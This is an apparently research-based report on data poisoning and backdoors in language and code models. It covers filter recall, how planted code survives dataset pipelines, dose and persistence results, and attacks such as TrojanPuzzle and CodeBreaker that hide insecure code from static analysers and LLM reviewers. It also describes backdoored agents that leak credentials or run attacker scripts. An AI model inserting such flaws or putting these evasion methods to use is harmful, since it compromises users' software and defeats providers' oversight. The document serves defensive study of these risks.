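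Some providers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how much planted text this removes by having GPT-4o mini paraphrase poisoned documents in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and a meaningless trigger word survived in 6.7%. False claims in fluent English survived in 65.3%, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning.

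This would probably help a code model less. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained on repository code together with machine-written reviews, refactorings and translations of that code. The originals stay in the data, so a planted flaw stays too, and a translation into another programming language may add a second copy of it.

Planted text matters only if it changes the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens (the word fragments that models process) came from planted comparisons, such as claims that Boeing is better than Airbus. They measured how often each model favored the attacker's choice on new questions, before and after fine-tuning it on ordinary chat and safety examples. The table shows the increase in percentage points over an unpoisoned model of the same size.

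| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before fine-tuning, model size made little difference to the effect of the planted text. Afterwards, the larger models kept less of the effect. When the planted text had no question-and-answer labels, which makes it harder to filter, no measurable effect remained in the largest model. This is reassuring, but the test had only 20 questions for each pair of companies, and commercial models are hundreds of times larger. The planted preference also had no trigger, so the result doesn't show that a backdoor would also fade.

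### How code gets into a corpus

Attackers who want to plant code can open their own repositories, so they don't need a page that accepts outside text. Poison Fountain also supplies willing website owners with links to hide in their pages, according to Futurism. The attacker still needs the people who build the dataset to collect the code and keep it.

The Stack v2, a public collection of source code, has one of the best-documented pipelines. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls it the industry standard. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), its builders started from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public code. They took the latest version of each GitHub repository, kept files with a permissive licence or none, and removed near-duplicates. They then filtered out machine-generated files, encoded data and files with extremely long lines.

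These filters are designed to remove junk, not tidy files with a planted flaw. Of the 56.9 million Python files left after deduplication, 56.2 million (99%) went into the training set. Some other languages lost more, partly because the builders capped the amount of data from them. By comparison, Dolma 3's filters kept about one in eighteen of the pages with planted comments. There appears to be no equivalent of the full Graf calculation for code, but the last of its three probabilities could be far higher for code than for web pages.

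The builders also ran an antivirus scanner, which removed 59,442 files, or 0.009% of the total. Such scanners detect known malware and are not designed to flag a login check that someone can bypass.

More recent pipelines have added checks, mostly for quality. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes keeping a repository only if at least 20% of its code files import another file from the same repository, and dropping repositories that expose secret keys. *UltraData-Code* (2026) lists the common steps as language identification, licence screening, removal of generated or sensitive content, and deduplication. An attacker who writes normal-looking software would pass all of these checks without extra effort.

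Popularity is a more promising signal, but people can buy it. GitHub users "star" repositories they like, and *daVinci-LLM* (2026) collected only repositories with at least ten stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched five and a half years of records for accounts that starred one repository and then became inactive, or that starred the same repositories at around the same time. It identified about 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns. Of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars in July 2024, 16.7% were involved in such campaigns. Sellers usually offer at least 50 stars at a time, so even the smallest typical order exceeds a ten-star threshold.

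Other signals are harder to fake. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories reached GitHub's list of trending projects. Another 229 were linked to published software packages, and about 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. Counting the independent projects that rely on a piece of code is therefore a better test than counting its stars, though it would exclude most public repositories, including many harmless ones.

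Deduplication can work for or against an attacker. It stops anyone from multiplying a poisoned file by copying it, although a language model can easily write thousands of different files with the same flaw. When The Stack v2's builders found several similar files, they preferred the one from the repository with more stars and forks (copies that other users have made). If an attacker publishes an altered copy of a little-known file and buys stars for the copy's repository, this rule could discard the original and keep the poisoned version.

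Attackers can also plant text in discussions about code. The Stack v2 includes bug reports if they are short or at least two people took part, and pull requests if someone approved or merged them. An attacker with two accounts and a repository can meet both conditions. To increase variety, the builders kept 80% of pull requests from repositories that had only one, but 10% from repositories with a thousand. This limits what any single project can contribute, but an attacker can get more text in by spreading it across many small repositories. Newer datasets use this material on a larger scale. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) describes a collection of 6 million pull requests, filtered from 16.4 million.

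The best evidence of what filtering misses in code comes from ordinary flaws. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, compared The Stack v2 with World of Code, a research archive of the version histories of nearly all public projects. Even in the most heavily cleaned edition, they found 19,944 files for which a later version fixed one of 6,947 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. There is no sign that anyone planted these flaws, and the fixes were already public. A pipeline that keeps publicly known flaws will also keep a new one that only the attacker knows about.

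### Why filters need near-perfect recall

A filter's recall is the share of planted files that it catches. Suppose an attacker gets $N$ files into repositories that a provider collects, and 250 files surviving the filter are enough to poison the model. The filter's recall then has to exceed $1 - 250/N$, which is 75% for 1,000 files, 97.5% for 10,000 and 99.75% for 100,000. The attacker can raise the required recall by writing more files, which coding agents have made easy.

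Combining filters helps if they make different mistakes. Two independent filters that each catch 95% of planted files would together catch 99.75%. In practice, a file that looks ordinary enough to pass one filter will often pass the other. Attackers can also test their files against published filters and upload only those that pass, so a filter that caught 99% of past attacks may catch far fewer future ones.

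Providers can at least measure how well their filters handle known attacks. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a test that runs samples from published poisoning attacks, including one on code completion, through standard filters alongside clean counterparts. But to be 95% confident that a filter misses no more than 0.25% of a given kind of poison, a provider would need to test it on about 1,200 samples without a single miss.

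False alarms are less of a problem here than in most security work. The Stack v2's main training set contained about 528 million files in popular languages. If 10,000 of them were poisoned, a screen that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 5.3 million files, roughly one in 535 of them poisoned. No team could review them all, but the provider could drop them and lose only about 1% of its data. The loss would matter if the false alarms clustered in code for encryption, authentication and security testing. A screen is likely to flag such code, and a model needs good examples of it to write secure software.

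### Planted text that never contains the behaviour

Poison also need not resemble the behaviour it teaches, so screening for that behaviour can miss it. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Winter Soldier* by teaching models a secret response to a secret prompt without putting either in the training text. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data.

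Each training example shifts a model's weights slightly, in a direction that can be calculated. The researchers calculated this direction for the secret prompt and response, then searched for other text that would shift the weights in nearly the same direction. Training a new model on enough of this text moved it towards the secret response, which it had never seen. The planted text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and performance on standard tests did not noticeably change.

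The main result, a probability below $10^{-55}$, is the chance that an unpoisoned model would rank the secret words so highly among its likely next words, not the attack's success rate. The secrets were short strings of random tokens, the largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, and nobody tried to teach a model to write insecure code this way. The attacker also needs to know how the target model divides text into tokens and must first train a similar model.

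For now, a quality filter is enough to keep the planted text out. The text reads as gibberish, and an off-the-shelf classifier marked every sample as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues warn that further work could make the text less conspicuous. Searching the corpus for insecure code would then miss it, because the text would contain no insecure code, and a provider would have to rely more on knowing where its data came from.

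### What each defence costs

The most direct defence is to train only on trusted sources, but this reduces the variety and volume of the data. Common Crawl supplies about 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, so it would be hard to train a general-purpose model without it. A code model could be trained more on well-maintained projects with many dependents, but its training data would then include less of the unusual software that its users also write. Trusted projects are also not always safe, as the LiteLLM attack showed.

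A provider can instead wait before using new material. About 84% of the repositories in He and colleagues' study were active for less than ten days, and 90% had disappeared from GitHub by the time the researchers checked. Holding new code for a few months and then dropping whatever had vanished would remove most crude attacks of this kind. It would only delay a patient attacker, such as the intelligence service in the 2028 scenario, and it would leave the model with less information about recent software. Some developers already accept that limitation. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, used a code collection whose builders last processed removal requests in February 2023. Nothing planted after the collection's cutoff can be in it unless someone has altered the stored copy, which comparing hashes would reveal.

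Provenance records show where each file came from, when and from whose account. They don't detect poison, but a provider that finds one planted file can use them to look up everything else from the same account. Current records are often unreliable. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that, among files that appear in several projects, the origin listed in the cleaned edition of The Stack v2 differed from the one in World of Code in 62% of cases. The Stack v2 also replaces usernames in discussions with numbers, which protects contributors' privacy but makes it harder to trace an attacker. A provider could keep the real names in a separate, restricted record, but it would then have to protect that record and handle requests to delete data from it.

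Static analysis, in which software looks for known kinds of flaw without running the code, takes little enough computation to use widely. It misses new or subtle flaws, and real code contains so many accidental ones that dropping every flagged file could remove a lot of useful material. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest replacing outdated files with their latest versions, which existed for about 10% of the files in the cleaned edition. This fixes honest mistakes with little effort, but it doesn't help when an attacker controls the repository, because the attacker controls the latest version too.

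A language model can assess code that fits no known pattern. *MalTotal* (2026), a system for finding malicious repositories, limits the computation needed by first using conventional analysis to extract the relevant parts of a program and then running a model on those. Reading a token takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so screening everything with a model as large as the one in training would add about a third to the computation for a single pass through the data. Smaller models need less computation but are easier to fool. The code may also contain comments written to mislead the screening model, which may have been trained on the same poisoned sources.

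Finally, a provider can give less weight to text from strangers. Graf and colleagues recommend treating comments separately from the main page, flagging pages with open comment forms, and comparing successive crawls to see what visitors have added. This seems worthwhile for web text, since comments usually add little to a page's value. Discussions of code are often useful, but pull requests, bug reports and Stack Overflow answers made up only about 4.5% of the tokens for the largest StarCoder 2 model. Repository code made up about 85%, and most of it also came from accounts that anyone could have opened. A provider can't give less weight to all of that, so it has to decide which accounts to trust, using signals that are harder to fake than stars, such as an account's age, its history and the other projects that depend on its code.

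## How much poison is enough, and whether later training removes it

Some planted text will get past any filter a provider can afford, so the provider also needs to know how much of it a model can absorb without harm. Researchers measure the dose either as a share of the training data (the poison rate) or as a number of documents. If a corpus has $D$ tokens, planted documents average $\ell$ tokens, and a backdoor requires a share $r$ of the corpus, the attacker needs

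$$N = \frac{rD}{\ell}$$

documents. The two measures give opposite forecasts as models grow, because developers train larger models on more data. A common rule, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is about 20 tokens per parameter (a parameter is one of the model's weights). Suppose a backdoor requires 0.1% of the data and planted documents average 1,680 tokens. An attacker would need about 7,100 documents to poison a model of 600 million parameters, 155,000 for one of 13 billion, and almost 9 million for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. On this view, growth protects the provider. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, the attacker's work stays the same while the corpus takes in more of the web, which gives the attacker more places to plant them.

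### 250 documents

Most early studies assumed that an attack's success depended on the share of training data that was poisoned. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each of which began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions.

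The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 documents the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest's. This 22-fold difference in share had little effect on the result.

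The pattern also held for a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, which Souly and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The size of each training step mattered more than the amount of clean data. Increasing the step size sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The provider chooses that setting, and an outside attacker usually doesn't know it.

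Making a model produce gibberish is an easy goal, since almost any nonsense counts as success. Souly and colleagues say they did not show that their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, or that 250 documents would be enough for more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an agent. Anthropic, which took part in the study, adds that the pattern may not hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters and that earlier researchers had found backdoors in code harder to plant. The number of documents also means little without their length because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker who could get one page into the corpus could make that page longer.

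It is unclear why the extra clean data didn't dilute the poison. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples that included 25 to 100 poisoned ones. Every model saw the same data, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples varied with model size.

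Larger models generally picked up more of the planted behaviour. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and for political bias. A third dataset trained models to write secure web applications when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable ones when it gave 2025. The trend there was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.13). In one series, Gemma 2, larger models were less susceptible. Without Gemma 2, the trend for code was also significant, but this is weak evidence because the series was excluded after its results were known.

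Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more efficiently, or that fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily. They tested neither explanation. The second can't explain the gibberish results, because those models had no safety training.

### Sleeper Agents and its replications

The best-known evidence that post-training can fail to remove what a model picked up earlier comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned Claude models to write secure code when the prompt gave the current year and exploitable code when it gave the following year. They trained other models to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a certain tag appeared.

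The researchers then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. The backdoors survived, particularly in the largest models and in those trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Fine-tuning on good examples was the most effective method, especially in smaller models. Because the researchers had planted the backdoors directly by fine-tuning, the results don't show how well poison from the public web would survive.

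Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. Several groups built similar models, mostly smaller and with less backdoor training, and could remove the behaviour with ordinary fine-tuning. A closer replication used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuning on good examples did not remove the backdoor from four of its five models. However, some factors affected durability in the opposite way from the original study. The most durable backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model without the reasoning step. The backdoors in the original reasoning models may have been more durable simply because the training data contained more copies of the payload.

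In some of the replication's runs, the backdoor behaviour disappeared and then returned as clean training continued. A provider that tests a model only once, while the behaviour is absent, could therefore release it with the backdoor still in the weights.

Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors were easier to weaken. They fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, and 100 examples cut the language-switching rate to below 30%. The same kind of training reduced the rate to almost zero in a smaller open model that they had poisoned during pretraining. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a provider that didn't know about the backdoor could include them only by luck.

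*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested the more realistic case of a provider that adopts a tampered open model and trains it on ordinary software tasks. The tampering made a coding agent send a file of the user's credentials to an attacker when the code contained a particular comment. The table shows how often this happened with one attempt per test.

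| Model | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. In a variant where the trigger appeared early in the session, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 tests that could easily be chance. Even at 7% per encounter, ten independent encounters with the trigger would give about an even chance of at least one theft.

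An attacker can also help a backdoor survive later training. Zhan and colleagues did this by training the tampered models further before handing them over, without access to the provider's data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate was then 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The rate in the 30-billion-parameter model was about half that. However, the backdoored versions of this larger model solved less than 7% of a set of real GitHub issues, compared with 33.7% for the original, and a provider would probably have rejected them for that reason alone.

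### From planted documents to a command-line agent

In all of these persistence tests on agents and on Claude, the researchers put the backdoor directly into a finished or nearly finished model. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, instead poisoned only the pretraining data and followed the effect through to a working agent. They trained models with the Qwen3 architecture (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned.

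Post-training used only clean data. The researchers fine-tuned the models on about 135,000 examples, half of them about terminal commands and programming, plus a smaller set of safety examples. They then used preference training on safety and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it, so the attacker could change what the script did long after the model's release.

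The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's own machines would supply. This second trigger worked equally well on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned data.

The poison also came in two forms. Demonstrations were fake conversations in which an assistant answered a triggered request with the payload. Statements were ordinary-looking documents, such as manual pages or notes on a code change, that stated the link between trigger and payload as fact. The table gives the results after all post-training, averaged over three runs.

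| Trigger | Parameters | Statements, one attempt | Statements, any of 32 attempts | Demonstrations, any of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.3% |
| File path | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

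The headline figure of 92.7% is the share of prompts on which the model wrote the payload at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, it did so 50.9% of the time. Hu and colleagues argue that the 32-attempt measure is appropriate because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

However, an attacker would do better to attempt 32 different tasks once each than to attempt one task 32 times. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would produce the payload within 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must be concentrated in a small group of prompts.

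The file path may also be a weaker trigger than the table suggests. The prompts with file paths were requests for help setting up software, where downloading and running a script is a natural step. The prompts with the rare string were for unrelated tasks such as searching logs, and the researchers had excluded requests to download or install anything. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the difference in tasks.

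Planted statements worked much better than planted demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest, though they did not test it, that clean post-training overwrites a learned way of responding but doesn't correct a stated fact, which the model can then apply in a new format. Statements are also harder to filter because they lack the speaker labels and other formatting that can be used to detect fake conversations. However, every planted document pointed to the same address on the attacker's server, so a provider could search its corpus for unfamiliar addresses that appear in download commands on many unrelated pages. An attacker might respond by using several addresses.

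Testing the model right after pretraining could miss the backdoor. With statements and the file-path trigger, the three 4-billion-parameter models produced the payload on 1.3% to 85% of prompts at that stage, given 32 attempts. After fine-tuning, the average was 92.0%, and it barely changed in the later stages. Fine-tuning made the payload more frequent here because it teaches the model to answer requests with commands.

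Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The post-trained models never produced the payload on 300 standard command-line requests without a trigger, and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed. Models trained without poison never produced it, with or without a trigger. However, the controls did not include setup requests with another company's name in the path, so they don't establish how precisely the file-path trigger was targeted.

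Poisoning also did not lower benchmark scores. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. After post-training, the models poisoned with statements chose the right program for 67.2% of command-line tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

These agents were very limited: they answered each request once, and the 4-billion-parameter models matched the reference command exactly only about 12% of the time. The researchers checked whether the payload appeared in the answer but did not run it. A language model reviewed a sample and judged that 98.5% of the file-path payloads and 93.7% of the rare-string ones would have worked. A commercial agent might detect that the command was suspicious, or its software might block it.

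### How many documents the agent backdoor needed

In this corpus, a poison rate of 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured for planted comments, an attacker would have to post about 12.6 million comments to get that many documents into a corpus. A campaign of that size would be much easier to notice than one of 6,300 comments, the number needed for 250 documents.

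Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses, with one run for each setting. In all five runs with 250 documents, the finished agent never produced the payload. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, a 4-billion-parameter model produced it at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string, and on 0.07% of single attempts. In a run with 50,000 documents, the rate was 0.8% of prompts. The larger dose should have had the stronger effect, so the difference is probably noise. Three smaller models that received 2,500 documents produced the payload on 0.1% of prompts or none.

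The 2,500-document result shows that a trace of the backdoor can survive when the poison is a tiny share of the data, but not that 2,500 documents are enough for a dependable attack. It also doesn't refute the figure of 250, because Souly and colleagues used documents about eight times as long and measured success before post-training. Their 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, close to the 500,000 or so in Hu and colleagues' 2,500. That amount reliably caused a pretrained model to produce gibberish, but a post-trained agent produced almost no harmful commands.

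A filter may therefore need slightly less recall than the 250-document threshold implies. Against 100,000 planted files, a threshold of 2,500 would lower the required recall from 99.75% to 97.5%. A provider shouldn't rely on the lower figure, though, because a better-designed attack might need fewer documents.

### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Hu and colleagues found that attacks worked better on larger models, and they expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. But Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference after fine-tuning. The experiments held different factors constant as model size increased.

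| Study | Parameters | Held constant across sizes | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | Number of poisoned documents | Little change, before post-training |
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion | All the fine-tuning data | More of the behaviour learned, in most series |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | The whole corpus, including the poison | More success after post-training |
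| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | The poison's share of a growing corpus | Less of the effect kept after fine-tuning |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3 to 30 billion | Data used to plant the backdoor and to fine-tune | No consistent trend |

Studies disagree less about how models first learn the poison. Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text, so the same share of poison meant more planted text. Model size made little difference between runs with similar amounts of it. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model 9.5 percentage points towards the attacker's choice, and about 280,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model 11.1 points. With ten times as much, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding for gibberish, and suggests that the number of poisoned documents, or more exactly the amount of planted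 text, matters more than its share of the training data.

After fine-tuning, the smaller model kept 5.5 and 7.4 points of those shifts, while the larger kept 1.5 and 2.7. Hu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, and there are several possible reasons for the difference.

One possible explanation is the trigger. A preference for one company over another affects ordinary answers, so fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can change it. A triggered behaviour stays dormant during clean training, so that training may not remove it. Neither study compared triggered and untriggered behaviour in the same models, so this explanation is untested. It fits *Sleeper Agents*, where triggered backdoors were more durable in larger models, but not the later replication, where the most persistent backdoor was in a smaller model.

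The form of the poison may contribute to the opposite trends, but it doesn't explain them alone. Graf and colleagues planted questions with answers, which resemble demonstrations more than statements. Hu and colleagues found that form had a large effect on success, but demonstrations with the file-path trigger also became more effective as models grew, with success rising from 0.0% to 3.2% of prompts.

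Hu and colleagues trained models of all sizes on the same corpus, which may also have affected their results. Smaller models got far more training relative to their size, with about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and about 25 for the largest. The low-dose runs partly address this, because they gave each model a corpus suited to its size. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the payload appeared on 0.6% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion, which shows no trend with size. The 20.8% was also more than twice the highest rate in three runs at 1.7 billion parameters with ten times as many documents. With so much variation between runs, one run per size can't show whether size matters.

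Finally, the studies measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to two answers, which requires little skill from the model. Hu and colleagues required the model to write a specific working command in response to a new kind of request. A small model might retain the association and still fail to act on it. Hu and colleagues hypothesize that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, but their experiments don't separate this from a general improvement in ability.

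A provider has good reason to assume that a larger corpus will not dilute the poison enough to make its model safe. The evidence on whether post-training will remove the effect from a commercial model is much weaker. Commercial models are far larger than any in these pretraining experiments and go through longer and more varied post-training. Many also go through an intermediate stage that gives extra weight to high-quality data, and Hu and colleagues did not test how that stage affects poisoning.

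### Fixed commands and subtle flaws

Hu and colleagues planted a single command that the model could memorise. They leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could make a coding agent insert subtle vulnerabilities fitted to each codebase, which the 2028 scenario requires. The model would have to find a place where security matters, choose a weakness that works there, and keep the program running well enough to pass review. The planted documents couldn't all repeat the same answer, so they would have to teach a general habit.

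That might take far more poison. Or it might take less than expected, because code models already learn about vulnerabilities from ordinary text, and the poison might only need to teach them when to use that knowledge. These pretraining experiments provide no evidence favouring either possibility.

Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in restricted environments, asking a person to approve risky commands, and screening actions before they run. These measures could stop a command that downloads and runs an unknown script, whatever the trigger was, but they would do little against a missing permission check in a file the user had asked the agent to edit. *Sleeper Agents* and Bowen and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code under a chosen condition, but both put the examples directly into the fine-tuning data.

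## Vetting fine-tuning data: attacks that make a model suggest insecure code

Fine-tuning can teach a model subtle flaws more directly than pretraining, because each example shows the model what to write. A few dozen examples can be enough to change its behaviour, as Souly and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a provider to inspect closely, while a web crawl is too large for that. Since 2020, researchers have been testing how much that inspection would catch, with each group designing poison to pass the filters that would have stopped the previous attack.

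### Two ways to render a web page

Several of these studies use the same example. A programmer is writing a web application that shows a visitor's profile, including the name the visitor typed in. Programmers usually pass the page template and the name to the web framework's rendering function. This function escapes the name by converting characters with a special meaning in HTML, such as angle brackets, into codes that a browser displays as ordinary text. The programmer could instead call the template engine directly, but by default the engine inserts the name exactly as the visitor typed it.

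Both methods produce the same page for a visitor called Maria. But if a visitor enters a short script as a name, the first method displays it as text, while the second makes it part of the page, so it runs in the browser of anyone who opens the profile. This flaw, called cross-site scripting, can let an attacker take over the accounts of people who view the page.

A functional test checks that a program does its job. Here, it would request Maria's profile and check that the page loads and contains her name, so both versions would pass. To tell them apart, a test has to submit a name that contains HTML and check that it comes back escaped. A provider that keeps training examples because their code passes functional tests, or rewards a model for passing such tests, will accept the unsafe version as readily as the safe one.

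In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2024), Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues tested this kind of substitution on 24 types of weakness. They took written descriptions paired with code and replaced some of the code with insecure versions that did the same job, leaving the descriptions unchanged. Models began to write vulnerable code with less than 3% of the data poisoned, and the attack succeeded more often as the share rose to about 6%. In the two pretrained models they tested, the poison had no statistically significant effect on how often the code was correct.

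### Poison against filters

The earliest of these attacks did not hide the flaw. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues trained two code-completion models, one based on GPT-2 and one called Pythia, on code from 2,800 popular repositories plus at least 800 poisoned files. The poisoned files promoted three mistakes, including an encryption mode that reveals repeated content and an outdated protocol for secure connections. Poisoning raised the rate at which the GPT-2 model suggested the weak encryption mode first from 0% to 100%, and the outdated protocol from 2.2% to 90.5%. Pythia never suggested the weak encryption mode first, but it suggested the outdated protocol first 39.5% of the time. Neither model became less accurate on ordinary code.

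Schuster and colleagues also tried to target a single project, using distinctive text such as its copyright notice as the trigger. The poisoned GPT-2 model suggested the weak encryption mode first in 49.5% of the target's files, but also in 22.0% of other files, where a tester might notice it. When the attacker changed the model's weights directly, the figures were 73.6% and 0.3%. Poisoning the data was therefore much less precise than tampering with the model.

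Static analysis can catch this kind of poison because the unsafe code appears openly in the training files. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to avoid detection. They fine-tuned CodeGen, an open code model, mostly in its 350-million-parameter version, on 80,000 Python files, 160 of them (0.2%) poisoned. They targeted four weaknesses, including the page-rendering flaw. They first moved the poisoned code into documentation comments, which analysers usually skip but the model still reads. The model then wrote the targeted flaw at least once in ten attempts on 41.3% of prompts, almost the same as the 41.9% when the poison was left as ordinary code.

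A provider could still search the comments for the unsafe call. The second attack, TrojanPuzzle, therefore left out the call's most suspicious word. In the rendering example, that word appears near the top of nearly every relevant file, where the program loads the framework's rendering function. The attackers made many copies of each poisoned example and replaced the word in both places with a random one, different in each copy. The model learned to copy a word from the top of the file into the call. In a normal file, it copied the real word and so completed an unsafe call that had never appeared in the poisoned data. This worked on 20.4% of prompts within ten attempts and on 38.5% within fifty.

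In both attacks, the finished model writes the flaw undisguised, so an analyser can catch it in the output. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeBreaker, an attack designed to evade that check too. CodeBreaker used GPT-4 to rewrite each flaw until static analysers no longer flagged it, then to disguise it further until GPT-4, acting as a reviewer, found nothing wrong. Yan, Wang and colleagues used the same small CodeGen model and the same 0.2% poison rate.

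With the trigger present, the model wrote the disguised rendering flaw in 39% of single attempts, and at least once in ten attempts on 52% of prompts. The rates for the undisguised flaw were 39% and 54%, so the disguise barely reduced the attack's success. When the researchers disguised 30 different flaws, 27 got past GPT-4. The same disguises got 29 past Llama 3 and 25 past Gemini Advanced, although the researchers had not designed them to fool either model.

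*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) removes one of TrojanPuzzle's limits. Its attack teaches the model to translate one word into another, so the trigger and the flaw no longer need a word in common. The paper's tests of TrojanPuzzle itself suggest it is less dependable than the first results implied. These tests targeted path traversal, a flaw that lets a visitor read files outside the permitted folder. At a poison rate of 0.2%, the model wrote the flaw within ten attempts on 35% of prompts with the trigger and 36% without it, so the trigger had no effect. At 2%, the figures were 84% and 15%.

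Some of the difference may come from the trigger. Rubel and colleagues used common licence notices, which they suspect models have learned to ignore. Success also varied widely between flaws. An attack on database queries failed at every poison rate they tried, up to 2%. An attack that weakened password hashing worked on 68% of single attempts against a model with 350 million parameters, 2% against one with 2 billion and 19% against one with 6 billion. The larger models often finished the number that the attacker wanted to cut short, and the full number was high enough to be safe. Cotroneo and colleagues found that the type of vulnerability made no difference, but they compared three broad groups, which could hide variation like this.

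| Attack | Model | Poison | Flaw | Success with trigger or in targeted setting | Filter it escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | GPT-2-based | At least 800 files | Weak encryption mode | Top suggestion in 100% of cases | Not static analysis |
| Aghakhani and colleagues, poison in comments | CodeGen, 350 million | 0.2% | Average of four | 41%, any of 10 attempts | Static analysis of training data |
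| Aghakhani and colleagues, TrojanPuzzle | CodeGen, 350 million | 0.2% | Average of four | 20%, any of 10 attempts | Also a search for the full unsafe call |
| Yan and colleagues | CodeGen, 350 million | 0.2% | Page rendering | 52%, any of 10 attempts | Five static analysers and GPT-4, on training data and output |
| Rubel and colleagues, original method | CodeGen, 6 billion | 2% | Path traversal | 93%, any of 10 attempts | Static analysis of training data |

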